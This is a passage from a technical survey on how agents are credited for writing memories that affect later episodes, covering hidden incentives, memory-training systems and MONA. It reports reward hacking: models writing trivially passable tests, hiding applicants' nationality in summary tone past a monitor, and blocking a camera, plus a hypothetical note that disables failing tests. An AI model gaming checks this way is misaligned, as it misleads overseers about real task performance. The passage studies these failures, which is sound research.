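Their model's weights stayed fixed, so selection could affect later writing only through the text that survived. A further step is needed for selection to affect the weights.

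### Keeping the better model

Choosing among models is one such step. The example can be extended to a long stream in which each episode can leave the note for the next. A model that always writes the note averages 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 per episode, and a model that never does averages 0.40. A developer who tests both on the stream and keeps the better one has selected for writing the note, whatever form of credit trained the models. If the developer wipes the bank before each test episode, the model that writes scores 0.35 and the other scores 0.40, so the developer keeps the one that doesn't write. Whether this kind of selection rewards notes can therefore depend on a test detail, such as wiping the bank, that nobody thought of as part of training.

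Selection like this is routine. Yan and colleagues train first on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, and start each stage from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on validation. In a toy case that Carlsmith credits to Mark Xu, a developer has a thousand agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. Any agent that can give up reward in the early games to do better in the last has an advantage. Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and that some, including researchers' choices between training methods, are too weak to worry about much.

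### Training on successful transcripts

Developers also fine-tune models to imitate only their own successful attempts. Sarukkai and colleagues tried this with the trajectories from their best banks. On ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model gained 23 percentage points over the starting agent, while the agent that read the trajectories as examples gained 20. The gains were 19 and 14 points on the crafting game, and 4 and 7 on database queries. The agent had produced those trajectories while reading earlier ones, so fine-tuning could carry habits from the bank into the model's weights.

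Training can reinforce copying a note even when the copying does not help the episode in which it happens. Suppose that half of 100 attempts at episode 2 inherit the note, and that every agent with the note also copies it into the bank for episode 3, which does not affect the score of episode 2. About 35 of the 50 attempts with the note succeed, compared with 20 of the 50 without it. The trainer keeps these 55 successful transcripts. The agent copies the note in 35 of them, or 64%, compared with 50% of all attempts.

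What the model learns from this depends on the prompt it sees during fine-tuning. If each transcript begins with the inherited bank, the model learns to copy a note already in its prompt. It did that before, and by the argument about the policy gradient, copying does not become more likely on average. If the trainer leaves the bank out of the prompt, perhaps to get a model that can do without it, the model learns to write the note unprompted about 64% of the time. The later score then raises the probability of writing the note only because the note tends to be present when scores are high.

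### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The worry that a learner might improve its scores by changing its own future inputs predates language-model agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the phenomenon and introduced the first tests for it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which builds on *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper they wrote with Shane Legg. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. Their main example is a news recommender that developers grade on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

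The shift need not be harmful. A collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Developers likewise want Monday's note to change what Tuesday's agent reads. The shift becomes a problem when it raises scores in a way nobody intended.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner does show the behaviour. In the two-episode example, the incentive to write is present because the note raises total reward by 0.25. It is hidden under own-episode credit and revealed under bank selection. Even under bank selection, an agent that never discovers a useful note won't pursue the incentive. Hiding the incentive doesn't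 rule out the behaviour, which may still appear for other reasons.

When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it's hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from it or it was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive that its training revealed. They called these tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

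In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops being random at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

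| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it has the same structure as writing the note. The training rule counts only the current reward, so an agent that follows it should defect. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE defected, as the derivation predicts, and in the first test ordinary gradient descent learned to guess zero.

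The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, every few steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the dilemma. With large populations and frequent replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the inner training rule had not changed. Learners in the prediction test also began to inflate their guesses.

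In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training produced cooperation even when the outer loop compared agents after every step, on that step's reward alone. They attribute this to correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it collects the benefit and scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defection scores +0.5 once, but that defection lowers its score on the next step. An outer loop can also produce cooperation by looking further ahead. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second round of REINFORCE, which added up the reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step.

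The recommender simulation was closer to a real system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made users of that type more interested in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so weak learners apparently couldn't exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows how much a training method amplifies it but doesn't measure how large it is among real readers.

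### How an average can reward the habit

The correlation effect doesn't need an outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates how much reward each action brings and mostly chooses the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore all future reward. If the previous move were equally often cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat its previous move, which can make the two estimates almost equal.

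In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07, and some much longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The runs are good evidence that the failure is possible, but a poor guide to how often it would happen.

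Later work makes the finding less surprising. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners of this kind cannot settle on a policy that stops being the best choice once the agent follows it. Steady cooperation is such a policy, because a steady cooperator would gain 0.5 by defecting once. This fits the unit test, where the successful cooperators kept lapsing into defection and returning to cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports similar cycles between two separate Q-learners. They spent much of their time cooperating when the reward for joint cooperation was high enough, though neither had the memory of past play needed to retaliate.

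The same mistake is easy to make with notes. Suppose an agent in the long stream alternates between long spells of writing notes and long spells of not writing them. Episodes in which it writes score about 0.65 and the others about 0.40, so a simple average of own-episode scores makes writing look better by 0.25. But among episodes that inherited the same bank, those in which the agent writes always score 0.05 lower. Episodes in a writing spell usually inherit a note from an earlier episode, and the simple average wrongly attributes that note's benefit to the new write.

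*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may show something similar in a working system. It presents MEMCON, a small controller that chooses when an agent retrieves memories and when it merges or deletes them. The controller keeps an average value for each operation and updates it with only the current task's reward. As Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, merging and deleting therefore get no credit for their effect on later tasks. Over 400 tasks, the share of decisions that merged or deleted memories nevertheless rose from 3.2% to 14.6%. MEMCON solved 56.8% of the tasks, compared with 53.8% for a version that could not merge or delete. A variant that credited merging and deleting with later rewards solved 57.3%, two more tasks than MEMCON.

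So the missing credit made very little difference here. Perhaps tidying helps within the same task, the controller's rule for trying out neglected actions was enough, or the averages carried over the benefit of earlier tidying, as they do in the Q-learning runs. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so a learner that acts for a later benefit in one copy has moved on before the benefit arrives. Another learner receives it and looks better in the next comparison.

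If two agents in the long stream exchanged banks after every episode, the agent that always writes would inherit a bank without the note and score 0.35, and the agent that never writes would inherit the note and score 0.70. Selection between them would then strongly favor the agent that never writes.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping failed in the recommender simulation. Combined with population-based training, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the users shifted, and without population-based training it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting, because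 the copies drift apart and a recommender that has adapted to one population is moved to users who want something else.

Memory banks diverge in the same way. A note that one project's tests need Redis doesn't help an agent on a different project, so swapping banks between projects would mostly cause confusion. Swapping them between agents on the same project is more workable, but it has a drawback that didn't arise in the unit tests, where any investment in the future counted as a failure. A developer who gives an agent a memory wants it to invest in later episodes, and swapping removes the reward for an honest, useful note as well as the reward for one that only makes the next score easier to get.

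## How are agents trained to write memories that help later tasks?

Several recent systems do the reverse of context swapping and deliberately reward an agent for writing memories that help in later episodes. They differ in how many later tasks count toward the reward. Other systems appear to reward a memory for its later usefulness but actually reward something else.

### SAGE pays a bonus across two tasks

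In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) train an agent on pairs of similar tasks with a method called SAGE. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. AppWorld's 750 tasks form 250 scenarios of three tasks each. In one scenario, the agent has to text any of the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment app Venmo. The next task changes the recipients and the wording.

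Before it acts, the agent usually writes a function, such as one that logs in to the phone app, and then calls it. If the function runs without an error, it goes into the skill library, whether or not the task succeeds. The agent starts the first task of a pair with an empty library and the second with whatever it saved during the first. Each task is an episode with its own score, r₁ or r₂, between 0 and 1. The trainer then computes two rewards:

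R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks pass in full and the second used a skill from the first; otherwise R₁ = r₁

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task passes in full and used a skill from the first; otherwise R₂ = r₂

If we suppose that a failed task still earns 0.5 for partial completion, the possible cases are:

| First task | Second task | Used a skill from the first? | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
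| Passes | Passes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Passes | Fails | Either | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fails | Passes | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fails | Passes | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fails | Fails | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent is rewarded for the later effect of what it wrote only in the first row. In the fourth row, it gets a bonus for using a skill from a failed task, but not for writing the skill.

SAGE builds on GRPO and makes eight attempts at each pair of tasks. All eight start the first task with the same empty library and then write different functions, so comparing their R₁ is a fair way to judge the writing. Comparing their R₂ is less fair because each attempt starts the second task with a different library.

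The bonus does not depend on whether the second task would have succeeded without the skill. Suppose the agent passes the second task with probability 0.8 from scratch and 0.7 using a clumsy function from the first task. The function's *counterfactual value*, the difference it makes to later performance with all else equal, is −0.1. But ignoring partial credit, the expected R₂ is 1.4 with the function and 0.8 without it. Training favours using the function as long as the success rate with it is more than half the rate without it. Writing the function also earns an expected bonus of 0.7 if the first task passes and the second uses the function.

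The saved skills helped. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and compared it with the same model trained by ordinary GRPO without a library. On the standard test set, the model trained with the library completed 72.0% of single tasks, up from 69.2% without it, and completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 51.8%. It averaged 12.1 steps, down from 16.4.

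Wang and colleagues also report that the agent generated 59% fewer tokens, but the library probably isn't the main reason. Before reinforcement learning, SAGE's model learned to imitate 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the GRPO baseline did not. When they gave the baseline the same imitation training, it used fewer tokens than SAGE (1,284 per task against 1,475), though it completed only 51.2% of scenarios.

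Another comparison removed both the bonus for writing skills and the bonus for using them, so that R₁ = r₁ and R₂ = r₂. The agent still worked through pairs of tasks with a growing library, but writing in the first task no longer earned reward from the second task's score, leaving only own-episode credit. Scenario completion fell to 55.4%. Because the experiment removed both bonuses at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

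A third version added 1 to each task's reward when both tasks passed, regardless of skill use. The agent trained with this version completed 56.6% of scenarios and used skills less than the agent trained with no bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed pairs of tasks without skills, so the bonus reinforced working without them. When the agent used a skill, its success rate was similar under all three rewards. SAGE's bonuses seem to have made the agent write and use skills more often without making each use more likely to succeed.

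Lengthening the chain to three tasks lowered scenario completion to 54.8% and increased the variation between evaluation runs. One likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the agent writes most of the relevant skills during the first task, which leaves little for the second task to add. Another is that the libraries diverge further with each task, which makes the comparison within a group noisier.

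### SkillOS trains a separate writer over a longer stream

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses longer chains and divides the work between two models. The reader (the "executor") attempts the tasks, and its weights never change. The writer (the "curator") sees each finished attempt and can insert, update or delete written skills. For the next task, a keyword search gives the reader up to five skills.

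The unit of training is a stream of ten tasks, each of which is one episode. The stream starts with an empty library, and its tasks are related, so a skill written after one has a fair chance of being useful for another. For household tasks in ALFWorld, the tasks in a stream share a type, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. For mathematics, a stream has between 5 and 12 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labels each problem with its topics, required skills, concepts, strategies and common pitfalls. The grouping procedure then selects problems that overlap but aren't near-duplicates, and each new problem must introduce at least one new concept or skill.

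At the end of the stream, the writer receives one reward:

r = task success + 1.0 × valid calls + 0.1 × content quality + 0.05 × compression

- **Task success** is the fraction of tasks completed, leaving out the first, which the reader attempts with an empty library. The success signal comes from the reader's own model, prompted to judge the transcript.
- **Valid calls** is the fraction of the writer's commands that run properly. An attempt to update a skill that doesn't exist would lower it.
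- **Content quality** is a score from another language model, which checks whether a skill is general, reusable, practical and faithful to what happened. This part is *approval-graded*, meaning that an overseer rewards the write on its apparent usefulness before anyone has used it.
- **Compression** is 1 minus the length of the library divided by the length of the text the writer was given. It discourages the writer from copying whole transcripts into the library.

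Suppose the reader completes six of the last nine tasks, all the commands are valid, the quality score averages 0.8, and the library is a tenth as long as the writer's input. The reward is 0.667 + 1.0 + 0.08 + 0.045 = 1.792. One more completed task would add 0.111, which is more than the whole content-quality term can add if its scores run from 0 to 1. The valid-command term is large, but once the writer has learned the command format, every attempt in a group earns about the same from it, so subtracting the baseline mostly removes its effect.

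On ALFWorld, with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B as both writer and reader, the reader completed 47.9% of tasks without memory, 53.1% with an untrained writer, and 61.2% with a trained one. ReasoningBank, the strongest outside baseline, reached 55.7%. The trained writer also did better than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 50.7% as the writer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the reader, however, the two writers were practically tied at 80.2% and 79.3%. The gains were smaller elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, success in WebShop, an online-shopping simulator, rose from 9.8% without memory to 16.5%, and average accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions rose from 69.6% to 73.8%.

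Ouyang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, again on ALFWorld. Success fell from 61.2% to 57.3% when random streams replaced related tasks, to 58.6% without the content-quality term, and to 60.0% without the compression term. The main result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs, so the last two drops are weak evidence on their own. The effect of related streams is more believable, partly because it is larger and partly because writing a memory can't bring much reward if later tasks have no use for it.

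Early in training, the writer mostly inserted new skills. As training progressed, it used more of its commands to revise old ones, and the revisions increasingly dealt with what to do when a plan fails. Deletions stayed rare.

### Which of the ten edits deserves the credit?

SkillOS assigns the same advantage to every token the writer produces during a stream. If the stream goes well, a useless edit after task 5 therefore gets as much credit as an excellent one after task 2. Edits made after task 10, the last task, also get that credit, though no later task can use them.

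*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) keeps SkillOS's reward and ten-task streams but updates the writer using only edits that pass two checks, called gates. An edit passes the first if a later task retrieves a skill that the edit changed, or would have retrieved the old version had the edit not been made. The latter case covers deletions. An edit passes the second if the reader's actions in such a task differ noticeably from its actions in four reference runs without skills, after allowing for how much those runs differ from one another.

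The gates only decide which edits receive credit. Whether that credit is positive or negative depends on the result of the whole stream. The second gate compares the reader's performance with and without skills, rather than with and without the particular edit, so an edit can pass because of another skill retrieved at the same time. Xiong and Tan therefore call the method approximate attribution and don't claim that it identifies causes.

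On ALFWorld, removing both gates lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the reader. Restoring only the retrieval check recovered 3.5 to 4.4 of those points. Updating on a random selection of edits, equal in number to those that pass the gates, did no better than updating on all of them, so the benefit comes from choosing the right edits rather than from training on fewer.

### Memory-R1 rewards the final answer

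Both SAGE and SkillOS reward skills based on performance on later tasks of the same kind. *Memory-R1* (2025) instead rewards factual notes based on answers to later questions. As its writer reads a conversation, it adds, updates, or deletes an entry for each new piece of information, or does nothing (a no-op). Memory-R1's successor, Memory-R2, reruns single sessions from a saved bank.

The choice matters most when new information resembles old. Suppose a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. A careless writer treats the second remark as a correction, deletes Buddy and adds Scout, while a better one updates the entry to say that the user has two dogs. The reader then uses the resulting memory bank to answer a question about the conversation, and the writer earns a reward only if the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Nobody labels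 the writer's individual actions as right or wrong, but a writer that deleted Buddy gets no reward when the question is how many dogs the user has.

This training deliberately rewards a later effect, but only a narrow one. It judges each update separately by the questions connected to it, so a note that helps with something unrelated brings no reward. The writer learns first while the reader stays fixed, and the reader then learns to pick out the relevant entries and answer from them. After training on only 152 questions, the pair did better than Mem0 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. Mem0 prompts an untrained model to choose among the same four actions.

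### Skill1 compares a new skill with the best old one

The agent in Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Skill1* (2026) is a single model that searches a skill library, ranks the results, attempts the task with the top-ranked skill and then writes a new skill based on the attempt. The trainer wants to reward new skills that improve on what the library already holds. It keeps a utility for each skill, a running average of the outcomes of tasks whose search returned that skill. The reward for writing a new one is

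R = r − Û

where r is 1 if the current attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and Û is the highest utility among the skills the search returned. If the best of these has a utility of 0.9, a success earns 0.1 and a failure earns −0.9. If the best has a utility of only 0.3, a success earns 0.7. The idea is that succeeding where the library has been weak probably produces a skill worth having. Only successful attempts can add a skill to the library.

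Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reward would measure whether the new skill improves later tasks. They use this formula because that outcome is not available when the update happens. A more basic limitation, which they do not discuss, is that R is already fixed when the agent starts writing the skill, because the attempt is over and the old utilities are known. A clear account of the attempt therefore earns the same reward as a muddled one, and this reward drops out of the expected policy gradient, as the benefit of an inherited note does.

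Subtracting the group's average doesn't change this, since that average is also fixed before the agent writes. So, on average, the agent can't learn from the reward which skill to write after a given attempt. The reward might still have side effects, such as favouring shorter or longer text, because GRPO divides by the length of the output.

Skill1 still completed 97.5% of tasks on ALFWorld, compared with 94.9% for RetroAgent, the best earlier system, and 77.6% for GRPO without skills. On WebShop it led RetroAgent by only 0.6 points. A version with no library completed 80.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, and one that stored raw transcripts instead of written skills completed 92.4%. Turning off only the reward for writing skills lowered success to 94.9%. That drop may come from side effects of the kind just described or from chance differences between training runs, so it is not good evidence that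 rewarding the agent for useful skills taught it to write more useful ones.

In Skill1, later outcomes raise or lower the utility of each skill in the library. That utility affects how the agent learns to rank skills and which ones the system discards when the library is full.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, rely on this kind of credit alone. Their system never changes the model's weights. Each memory has a value Q, and after every task the system updates the values of the memories it put into the prompt:

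Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

With α = 0.1, a memory valued at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a task that scores 1 and falls to 0.45 after one that scores 0. For a new task, the system first finds memories from similar situations, then chooses among them based on both similarity and value. Later scores therefore continue to affect how a memory is used for as long as the agent encounters new tasks. The scores do not train the model that writes the memories, so the way it summarises attempts does not change.

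Zhang and colleagues compare their system with MemP, which manages memory by fixed rules, on tests of coding, household tasks, operating-system and database work, and difficult exam questions. The share of tasks solved at least once was 3.8% higher on average for their system. Both systems made repeated passes through the same tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how well they handle new ones. On unfamiliar tasks, with the memory bank frozen, the advantage was 2.8%.

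### CAMG-RL keeps the benefit inside one episode

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, avoid having to assign credit across episodes by making single episodes very long. Their method, CAMG-RL, trains an agent on online shopping, software repair, research with a search tool, and building machine-learning models. The episodes don't fit in the model's context window, so the software periodically clears the context but leaves the agent's files on disk. Before each clearing, the agent has to update a file called CONTINUATION.md, and it can also create any other files.

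In the shopping tasks, the agent makes purchases over six sessions, and the software erases the conversation between sessions. The agent needs notes because later purchases depend on earlier ones. To a user this would look like memory carried from one visit to the next, but in training the six sessions form one episode with one return. The ordinary episode reward therefore captures all the effects of a note, and no separate bonus for memory is needed. Luo and colleagues list the restriction to one episode as a limitation and suggest extending the method across episodes.

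Within that limit, they have unusually direct evidence that the notes matter. Blanking the trained agent's saved files when its context was first cleared lowered average success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5 points. The agent's success therefore depended on what the files contained, not just on the act of writing them.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model completed 54.4% of tasks on average, up from 17.4% before training. The best alternative, CompactionRL, which learns to summarise its own context, reached 48.0%. When Luo and colleagues excluded only the agent's memory-related outputs from the weight updates, average success fell to 21.1%. An agent trained with CONTINUATION.md as its only memory file reached 41.8%.

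The form of the memory also made a difference. AgeMem, a baseline with six special memory commands, averaged just 25.3%. A reward can reinforce memory writes only if the agent sometimes makes them, and during training the AgeMem agent tried those commands in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed a full cycle of storing, retrieving and using a memory. Under CAMG-RL, the share of episodes with such a cycle, not counting the compulsory file, rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. Luo and colleagues point out that the base model saw many ordinary file commands in its earlier training, and they found that these commands are less surprising to it than AgeMem's.

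### Whose improvement do the scores measure?

A higher score after training could mean that the writer leaves better notes, that the reader uses them better, or that the reader has improved at the tasks and hardly needs notes. How easily an experiment can separate these explanations depends on which model the trainer updates.

| System | Do later scores reward the write? | Over how many tasks? | Which role learns? |
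|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Yes, if the skill is used and both tasks pass | 2 | One model in both roles |
| SkillOS | Yes | 10, or 5–12 for reasoning | Writer only |
| EASE | Yes, for edits that pass the gates | 10 | Writer only |
| Memory-R1 | Yes, through answers | One update and its questions | Writer, then reader |
| Skill1 | No | Current task only | One model in both roles |
| MemRL | No, they only affect retrieval | No fixed limit | Neither |
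| CAMG-RL | Only within the episode | 1 | One model in both roles |

In SAGE, nearly all of the improvement on single tasks came from the model getting better at doing them unaided, rather than from its library of learned skills. The reinforcement-learning stage raised completion of single tasks from 55.2% to 72.0% with the library. When Wang and colleagues tested the model before and after this stage with the library kept empty, completion still rose from 54.8% to 71.4%. The library did raise the share of fully completed scenarios, a stricter measure, from 54.8% to 60.7%, and it cut the number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1.

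SkillOS (Ouyang et al.) trains the agent that writes memories and freezes the agent that reads them, so the rise in ALFWorld success from 53.1% to 61.2% must come from the writer. A writer trained with one reader also helped other readers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A writer trained with a frozen reader may learn what suits that reader. Xiong and Tan trained three SkillOS writers, each with a different reader, and then tested every pairing. Each writer did best with the reader it had trained with, and mismatched pairs scored 2.3 to 10.0 points lower than matched ones. Some mismatched pairs scored lower than the reader did without memory. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B scored 33.3 without memory, 40.6 with skills from the writer trained with it, and 32.1 with skills from the writer trained with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the same mismatch lowered its score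 from 24.9 without memory to 22.1.

This is why EASE also gives its writer a running profile of the reader, based on the last 16 tasks. The profile records, among other things, how often the environment rejects the reader's actions, how well the reader recovers from failures and whether it uses the skills it retrieves. If the reader keeps attempting impossible actions, the writer can add explicit checks to the skills. A more reliable reader may do better with shorter skills.

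The average score of one EASE writer trained with all three readers was 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than that of each reader's own SkillOS writer. With three readers not used in its training, it scored 2.1 to 3.8 points higher than the best SkillOS writer. Without a description of the reader, success on ALFWorld fell by 7.5 to 9.5 points, and the shared writer did worse than all three reader-specific writers. Giving it only basic facts about the reader, such as model family and size, recovered at most 4.6 points of that loss.

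## Should a memory write be graded by approval or by later outcomes?

In SkillOS, EASE and Memory-R1, memory writes are mainly *outcome-graded*, meaning that the reward depends on how later tasks turn out. The alternative is to rely mainly on an overseer's approval of each note when the agent writes it. SkillOS uses approval only for its small content-quality term. The argument for relying mainly on approval comes from research on *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task.

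### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with reward hacks that need at least two steps to get a high reward. No single step is enough, so an overseer who looks at each step may find nothing wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover these hacks because it credits an action with the rewards that come after it.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

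r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The sum does not include outcomes after the step. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the MONA objective has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that a useless action will help.

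### What happened in the three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, for example by giving them all the same expected output. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. (To leave room for improvement, the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, which probably affected how it explored.)

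The second environment is the closest to memory writing, because in the second step the model can read only the text it wrote in the first. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. In this synthetic data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model could therefore get more reward by smuggling the nationality into the rewritten text, though a monitor penalised any mention of it.

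Under ordinary training, the model conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the model's score, so its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made little difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

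The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Fully short-sighted agents did not learn this trick, unlike agents that optimised over more steps. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

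The approval in that test was originally an exact calculation of the intended behaviour's value. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour from examples. In the original team's released results for a neural-network agent, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. Under MONA, it never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result leaves open how well learned approval prevents hacking.

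### Applying this to one memory write

None of these experiments trained an agent with lasting memory, so applying MONA's logic to memory is untested. Crediting an agent only for outcomes in its own episode already provides the short-sighted optimization that MONA calls for. Approval would give the agent a reason to write memories even though it gets no credit for how they affect later episodes.

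In the earlier example, writing a note lowers the reward in episode 1 by 0.05 and raises the chance of success in episode 2 from 0.40 to 0.70. If an overseer reads the note and estimates its benefit at 0.25, writing it is worth −0.05 + 0.25 = +0.20. If the overseer estimates 0.03 instead, writing it is worth −0.05 + 0.03 = −0.02, and training discourages it even though the note helps in episode 2.

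Now suppose the agent could write a different note: "Set SKIP_SLOW=1 before running the tests." This setting switches off the tests that usually fail, which raises the chance of a passing score in episode 2 to 0.90. Cross-episode credit makes this note worth −0.05 + 0.50 = +0.45, more than the +0.25 it gives the honest note. An overseer who takes the note for a minor time-saving tip might estimate its benefit at 0.02, which makes it worth −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03. Training on that estimate discourages the note because the overseer didn't predict its benefit, even though the overseer never noticed anything wrong.

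The protection fails if the overseer overrates the tip. At an estimate of 0.10, the note is worth +0.05 and training reinforces writing it. MONA also doesn't change the incentive in episode 2, where own-episode credit still rewards the agent for following the tip once it is in the bank. Finally, optimization has to stay short-sighted throughout the training process. If the developer later keeps whichever model does best over a long stream with a persistent memory bank, later scores again influence which model is selected.

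### How the overseer arrives at an estimate

MONA's benefit depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column of this table applies each one to a note:

| Source of the approval | Applied to a note |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Would this note help me with the next task? |
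| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | Would it help the agent? |
| A stronger predictor does the forecasting | A research team or prediction market estimates the note's effect |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | The overseer tries a sample task with the note |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | A copy of the agent tries practice tasks with the note |
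| The overseer uses the real outcome | The next episode's score becomes the approval |

The last row amounts to cross-episode credit. Farquhar and colleagues expect the kind of approval in the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

They also tested an approach from further down the list. In the loan environment, a frozen model decided on each rewritten application, and the quality of its decision served as the approval for the rewriting step. Hacking returned even though the training was still short-sighted. The writer learned to use a tone that led the frozen model to take nationality into account.

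A memory writer trained with a frozen reader, as in SkillOS, could likewise learn whatever wording raises that reader's score.

The overseer of a memory should estimate whether a note will help a later agent do the task, not whether it will raise the score. A perceptive overseer who was asked about the score would approve of SKIP_SLOW. Similarly, if a prediction market asked whether a loan summary will lead to a high reward, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet yes, which would reward the hack.

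### How well do judges assess memories?

Two memory systems have tested a judge's opinion as an addition to outcome rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SaliMory*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to manage a conversational assistant's memory, with histories of up to 80 turns as the unit of training. One part of the reward depends on the answer to a later question. For another part, GPT-4o reads the finished memory bank and estimates the fraction f of entries that are faithful to the conversation and the fraction v that are too vague to act on. With q = f(1 − v) and a positive constant c, this part is

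−2c(1 − q) + cq

Zhang and colleagues argue that the doubled penalty teaches the writer to omit a marginal memory rather than store a vague one. But the formula simplifies to 3cq − 2c, and the −2c is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average removes it. If the writer does learn this, it must be because q falls when it adds a vague entry. The formula also gives full marks to a bank with a single perfect entry, so the reward for correct answers has to discourage the writer from storing too little.

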